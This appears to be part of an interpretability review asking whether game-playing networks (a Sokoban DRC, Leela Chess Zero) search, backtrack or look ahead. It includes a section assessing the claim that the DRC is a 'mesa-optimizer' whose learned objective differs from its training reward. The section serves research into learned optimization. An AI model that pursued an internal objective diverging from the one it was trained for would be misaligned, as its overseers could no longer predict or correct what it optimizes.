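The theory fits a wall that appears during an episode better than a dead end that a network finds while planning. Tewari counts damage forwards, from a broken action to the actions that depend on it. In the constructed maze, the moves to P and Q don't depend on what happens at R, so this count treats them as undamaged, but backtracking has to remove them. The theory can help decide whether a plan is worth saving, but it doesn't determine how far to backtrack.

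It also changes how one should judge a network that keeps an old plan. No other agent relies on a plan that exists only in a network's activations, so the penalty for departing from it is probably close to zero. If computing a new plan also carried no penalty, Tewari's basic model would favour replanning after almost any disturbance, though the agent may do equally well with small repairs if those carry no penalty either. Under repeated disruptions, any fixed penalty for revising makes it best to tolerate small faults and keep a plan that the agent wouldn't choose afresh. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall, their agent sometimes ignored the new shortcut. The agent's penalty was 0.01 per step, so a shortcut that saves six moves is worth about 0.06, and ignoring it may be a reasonable way to avoid revising rather than a failure to evaluate the plan.

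A good agent doesn't always need to measure the damage before it revises its plan. Suppose, using the same illustrative values and no stability penalty, that the damage is equally likely to reach 12 or 52 per cent of the plan. Finding out which of the two it is would be worth about 1.1, compared with 3 for computing a new plan. If the damage is always well above the threshold and replanning is better than giving up, finding out is worth nothing, and the agent should replan without checking. A network trained on such problems might revise at the right times without representing how badly its plan had failed, so a probe for the amount of damage could find nothing.

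## Does a revised plan show that a policy searches?

A network can replace a bad plan with a good one without searching. Taufeeque and colleagues define search strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. A revision shows only that the network held one plan and then another. It may never have held both at once or compared them. The table applies this definition to the main cases.

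| Case | Several plans | Evaluation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | Yes, in its log | Predicted returns | Usually the move with the best simulated return |
| Simulated walks in small mazes | One at a time | Whether the walk reached the goal | The next move shifts towards a successful walk |
| Sokoban DRC | Several partial routes at once | Disputed | Inhibition between directions |
| Dead-end filling in mazes | No | Of squares, not routes | The squares left open |
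| Huginn | Several answers, but no plans | Not shown | The answer in the lead at the end |
| Written search traces | Yes, in the text | Yes, in the text | Yes, but the text may not produce the answer |

Thinker best fits the description of a policy that searches, but its designers supplied much of the search procedure. The DRC is harder to judge because nobody built any part of a search into it.

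### Two verdicts on one network

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search explicitly, mainly because of the A* comparison and because their Value probe did not find separate values for different plans. The probe result is weak evidence, because the critic estimates the return from what the agent will probably do, which does not obviously require storing values for plans that the agent will reject. Taufeeque and colleagues added that their other evidence was consistent with both search and a network that refines its plan with heuristics.

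Four of the same researchers later reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same network. In their ICLR 2026 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe competing paths, a process that prunes them, and activations that resemble a Q function, which estimates the return from an action in a given state. They also claim that the network is an agentic "mesa-optimizer", a term explained below.

The later experiments settle part of the disagreement by showing that the network generates several partial plans and selects among them. Two routes for one box can be active in the path channels at the same time, and cutting the inhibition between them stops the network from choosing one. It is less clear whether the network evaluates the plans.

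### Is local inhibition evaluation?

Evaluating a plan means scoring it by where it leads. The winner-takes-all mechanism compares only the strengths of different directions at one square. This comparison is a crude evaluation of whether a path is blocked, but only because the strengths carry information from further along each path. For example, a wall several squares away can weaken one direction at a junction and let another win.

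It carries little information about how good an unblocked path is. When the experimenters started the network with two half-built paths, it could keep the longer one. That result is evidence against the network comparing path lengths, but not against it searching, because breadth-first search also accepts the first path to connect without comparing lengths. Breadth-first search finds a shortest path because it extends all paths from the same start at the same rate. If it were given a long path two squares from the goal and a short path three squares from the goal, and it extended each by one square in turn, it would return the long one.

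The more serious gap is that the backtracking Taufeeque and colleagues traced responds to walls, but whether a route is good in Sokoban often depends on the other boxes. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain how the agent switches between boxes. Sometimes it pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and comes back to the first, which saves walking. The agent could choose that order by comparing whole plans or by following a simple rule, such as pushing the nearest box next.

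An experimenter could test whether a network evaluates a route's consequences for the whole board by using pairs of levels that share the same open route for one box. In one level the route is harmless, and in the other it traps a second box several pushes later. If the network does evaluate those consequences, its representation of the route should become weaker in the second level, even though no wall blocks the route.

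### The mesa-optimizer claim

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Training a network is an optimization process, and if the resulting network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer. Its internal objective may differ from the one used in training.

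Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC qualifies because it has an internal planning process and a learned value function. They also argue that this value function differs from the training reward because it doesn't account for a plan's length, and that the difference is harmless.

There is strong evidence for a planning process but weaker evidence for an explicit objective. Targets support paths and walls suppress them, so the surviving paths tend to be passable routes from boxes to targets. However, this criterion for paths is spread across the weights that start, extend and suppress them. In a breadth-first search program, one can replace the goal test without changing anything else. A similarly replaceable part of the DRC would be good evidence for an explicit objective. To look for one, an experimenter could cancel the signals from a real target, add them at an empty square, and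 see whether the network plans a route to that square and backtracks when the route fails.

A preference for whichever path connects first isn't a separate objective either. Breadth-first search has the same preference because of the order in which it extends paths, but its goal is still to reach the target. By the 2019 definition, the DRC is a plausible candidate for a mesa-optimizer, but the claim that it settles the question is too strong.

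### Revising a plan without comparing plans

The strongest alternative explanation is that the network has learned heuristics that each cover several moves. One heuristic might draw arrows along a corridor whenever a box stands at one end and a target at the other. Another might erase arrows that require the player to stand inside a wall. Applied repeatedly, such rules could turn a bad plan into a good one without any step that compares two plans.

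In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet that carries nothing from one move to the next, yet a probe on its activations predicted future box directions with an F1 of 84.5 per cent. The network computes its plan afresh at every move, and the plan doesn't improve over successive moves. It solved 59.4 per cent of medium levels, compared with 76.6 per cent for the DRC, so memory probably helps, although the two networks differ in other ways. The ResNet's layers could contain heuristics or a short parallel search, and the probe results don't distinguish between the two.

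A second rival is parallel relaxation, in which every square repeatedly updates a value from its neighbours' values. In the small maze from the beginning, fix the value of the exit G at 1 and update every other square by

V(x) ← 0.9 · max V(y)

where y runs over the open neighbours of x. Suppose the network starts with a bad guess of 0.8 for A, which leads to the dead end, and 0.5 for every other square. At the junction J, the best move is towards A. After one update, A has fallen to 0.45 and C, which is next to the exit, has risen to 0.9. The best move at J now leads to C.

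An observer drawing arrows would see the plan change from the dead end to the exit, but the process never stores a route, follows it to B or undoes it. It only compares the neighbours of each square. This is still a form of planning, called value iteration. Whether it counts as search depends on whether a single step with a value attached is a "partial plan", which the strict definition leaves open.

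These accounts lead to different expectations.

| Account | On larger boards | After an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Search over paths | Needs more ticks for longer routes, but uses the same procedure | Blocking one path lets a rival win; a half-built path can affect the result |
| Parallel relaxation | Also needs more ticks as distances grow | The starting values stop mattering once the map has settled |
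| Multi-step heuristics | Fails where the required patterns are unfamiliar, even with more ticks | Edits work best when they complete a familiar pattern |

The results on larger boards seem to be evidence for heuristics rather than search. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the DRC, with their substitute for its final layer, on levels collected from the web. It solved 221 of 486 levels within 10×10 squares, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Larger levels may also be harder for other reasons, but the zig-zag levels kept the same layout as the board grew, and the network failed at 16×16 no matter how many thinking steps it had.

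But weight steering let the same network solve larger zig-zag levels. Steering only multiplies existing weights, so it can't have taught the network new patterns for large boards. The network was probably already using a local procedure that works at many sizes. This is evidence against a collection of heuristics for whole layouts, but the network could still be using small heuristics, which differ little from steps of a search. The extension kernels, for example, roughly implement "continue straight until something blocks the path".

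Interventions help separate search from relaxation. If values fall with distance, as in the example, the map eventually settles on the shorter route whatever the starting values. The DRC instead kept a longer route that the experimenters had partly built, so its final plan depended on its earlier state. That counts against pure relaxation, but not against a mixture in which values spread and winner-takes-all inhibition then keeps whichever route is ahead early on. The network's recovery from forced plans in the 2024 tests doesn't show whether it searches, because parts of the original plan may have survived the edits.

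### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the tree search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves. It is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each puzzle has a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move.

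They tested whether the network uses information about the third move when it chooses the first. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected the network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If the answer got worse, that square had held information the network needed.

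At layer 10, copying the activations at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest reduction from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

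This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult puzzles. The experiments follow one correct line of play and don't show whether the network first considered and dropped another, so they aren't evidence of backtracking. They aren't evidence about halting either, because the network runs its 15 layers once for every position, easy or hard. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares lines.

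Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to alternative lines and to the seventh move, though the evidence for the seventh move is weak. He reports that disturbing the squares in one line often makes the network choose the other. This suggests that both lines influence the answer, as the first part of the definition of search requires. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because damaging the support for one would help the other under almost any mechanism.

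Cruz also found that the network's internal mechanisms vary with the type of puzzle. The attention head that matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's destination square matters much less in other puzzles. This variation could come from a general search procedure with specialised parts, but a collection of tactical heuristics would also produce it. Training encourages such heuristics because the network has to match the results of tree searches but doesn't have to reproduce their steps.

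### Moves that the network finds and loses

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines whether Leela's preferred move changes between layers. The researchers found each layer's preferred move by removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the network's output. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice.

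These changes of candidate move may not be changes of plan. A reading from layer 5 shows what the network would play if the later layers added nothing, which doesn't happen in normal use. Move rankings in the middle layers are almost uncorrelated with the final ranking. Some early readings may therefore be by-products of unfinished computation.

The most informative cases are puzzles in which a middle layer favours the right move and the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The network still represented the winning continuation and used it. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, its value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose, so the network had dropped a line that hadn't failed.

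Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. When they edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of them. However, the edit probably does more than stop the late layers from overriding the correct move. On a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that the original network had solved. Encouraging attack should improve results on puzzles chosen for their winning attacks, whatever caused the original mistakes.

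Even so, these cases show why a revised plan shouldn't be taken as proof that the policy evaluated its options. Leela's late layers make it much stronger overall but also replace some correct moves with worse ones. A general preference for safe moves could produce both effects, even if the network never compared where the candidate lines lead.

### Search without a visible revision

A policy can also search without visibly revising its plan. Breadth-first search in the small maze extends the branches towards A and C together. If an observer records a plan only when a route reaches the exit, the first recorded plan is S-J-C-G, and it never changes. A depth-first search that happens to try C first also goes straight to the exit, although it would have backtracked from a dead end. A policy may therefore show no revision because of the maze or because it explored in a good order.

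Readings taken between passes can also miss search that happens within a pass. A network could compare several routes in one pass, and the readings would show only the route it chose. The ResNet's plan doesn't improve from move to move, but its layers could still compare routes before each move.

To detect this kind of search, an experimenter has to change an option that the network didn't choose. Suppose a policy always takes the left of two routes, and its plan shows the left route from the first reading. The experimenter could leave that route unchanged and improve the predicted outcome at the end of the right one, either on the board or in the activations that represent it. If the policy switches only when the right route becomes better than the left, its choice depends on both outcomes. If it stays on the left however good the right route becomes, the steady plan was probably a habit.
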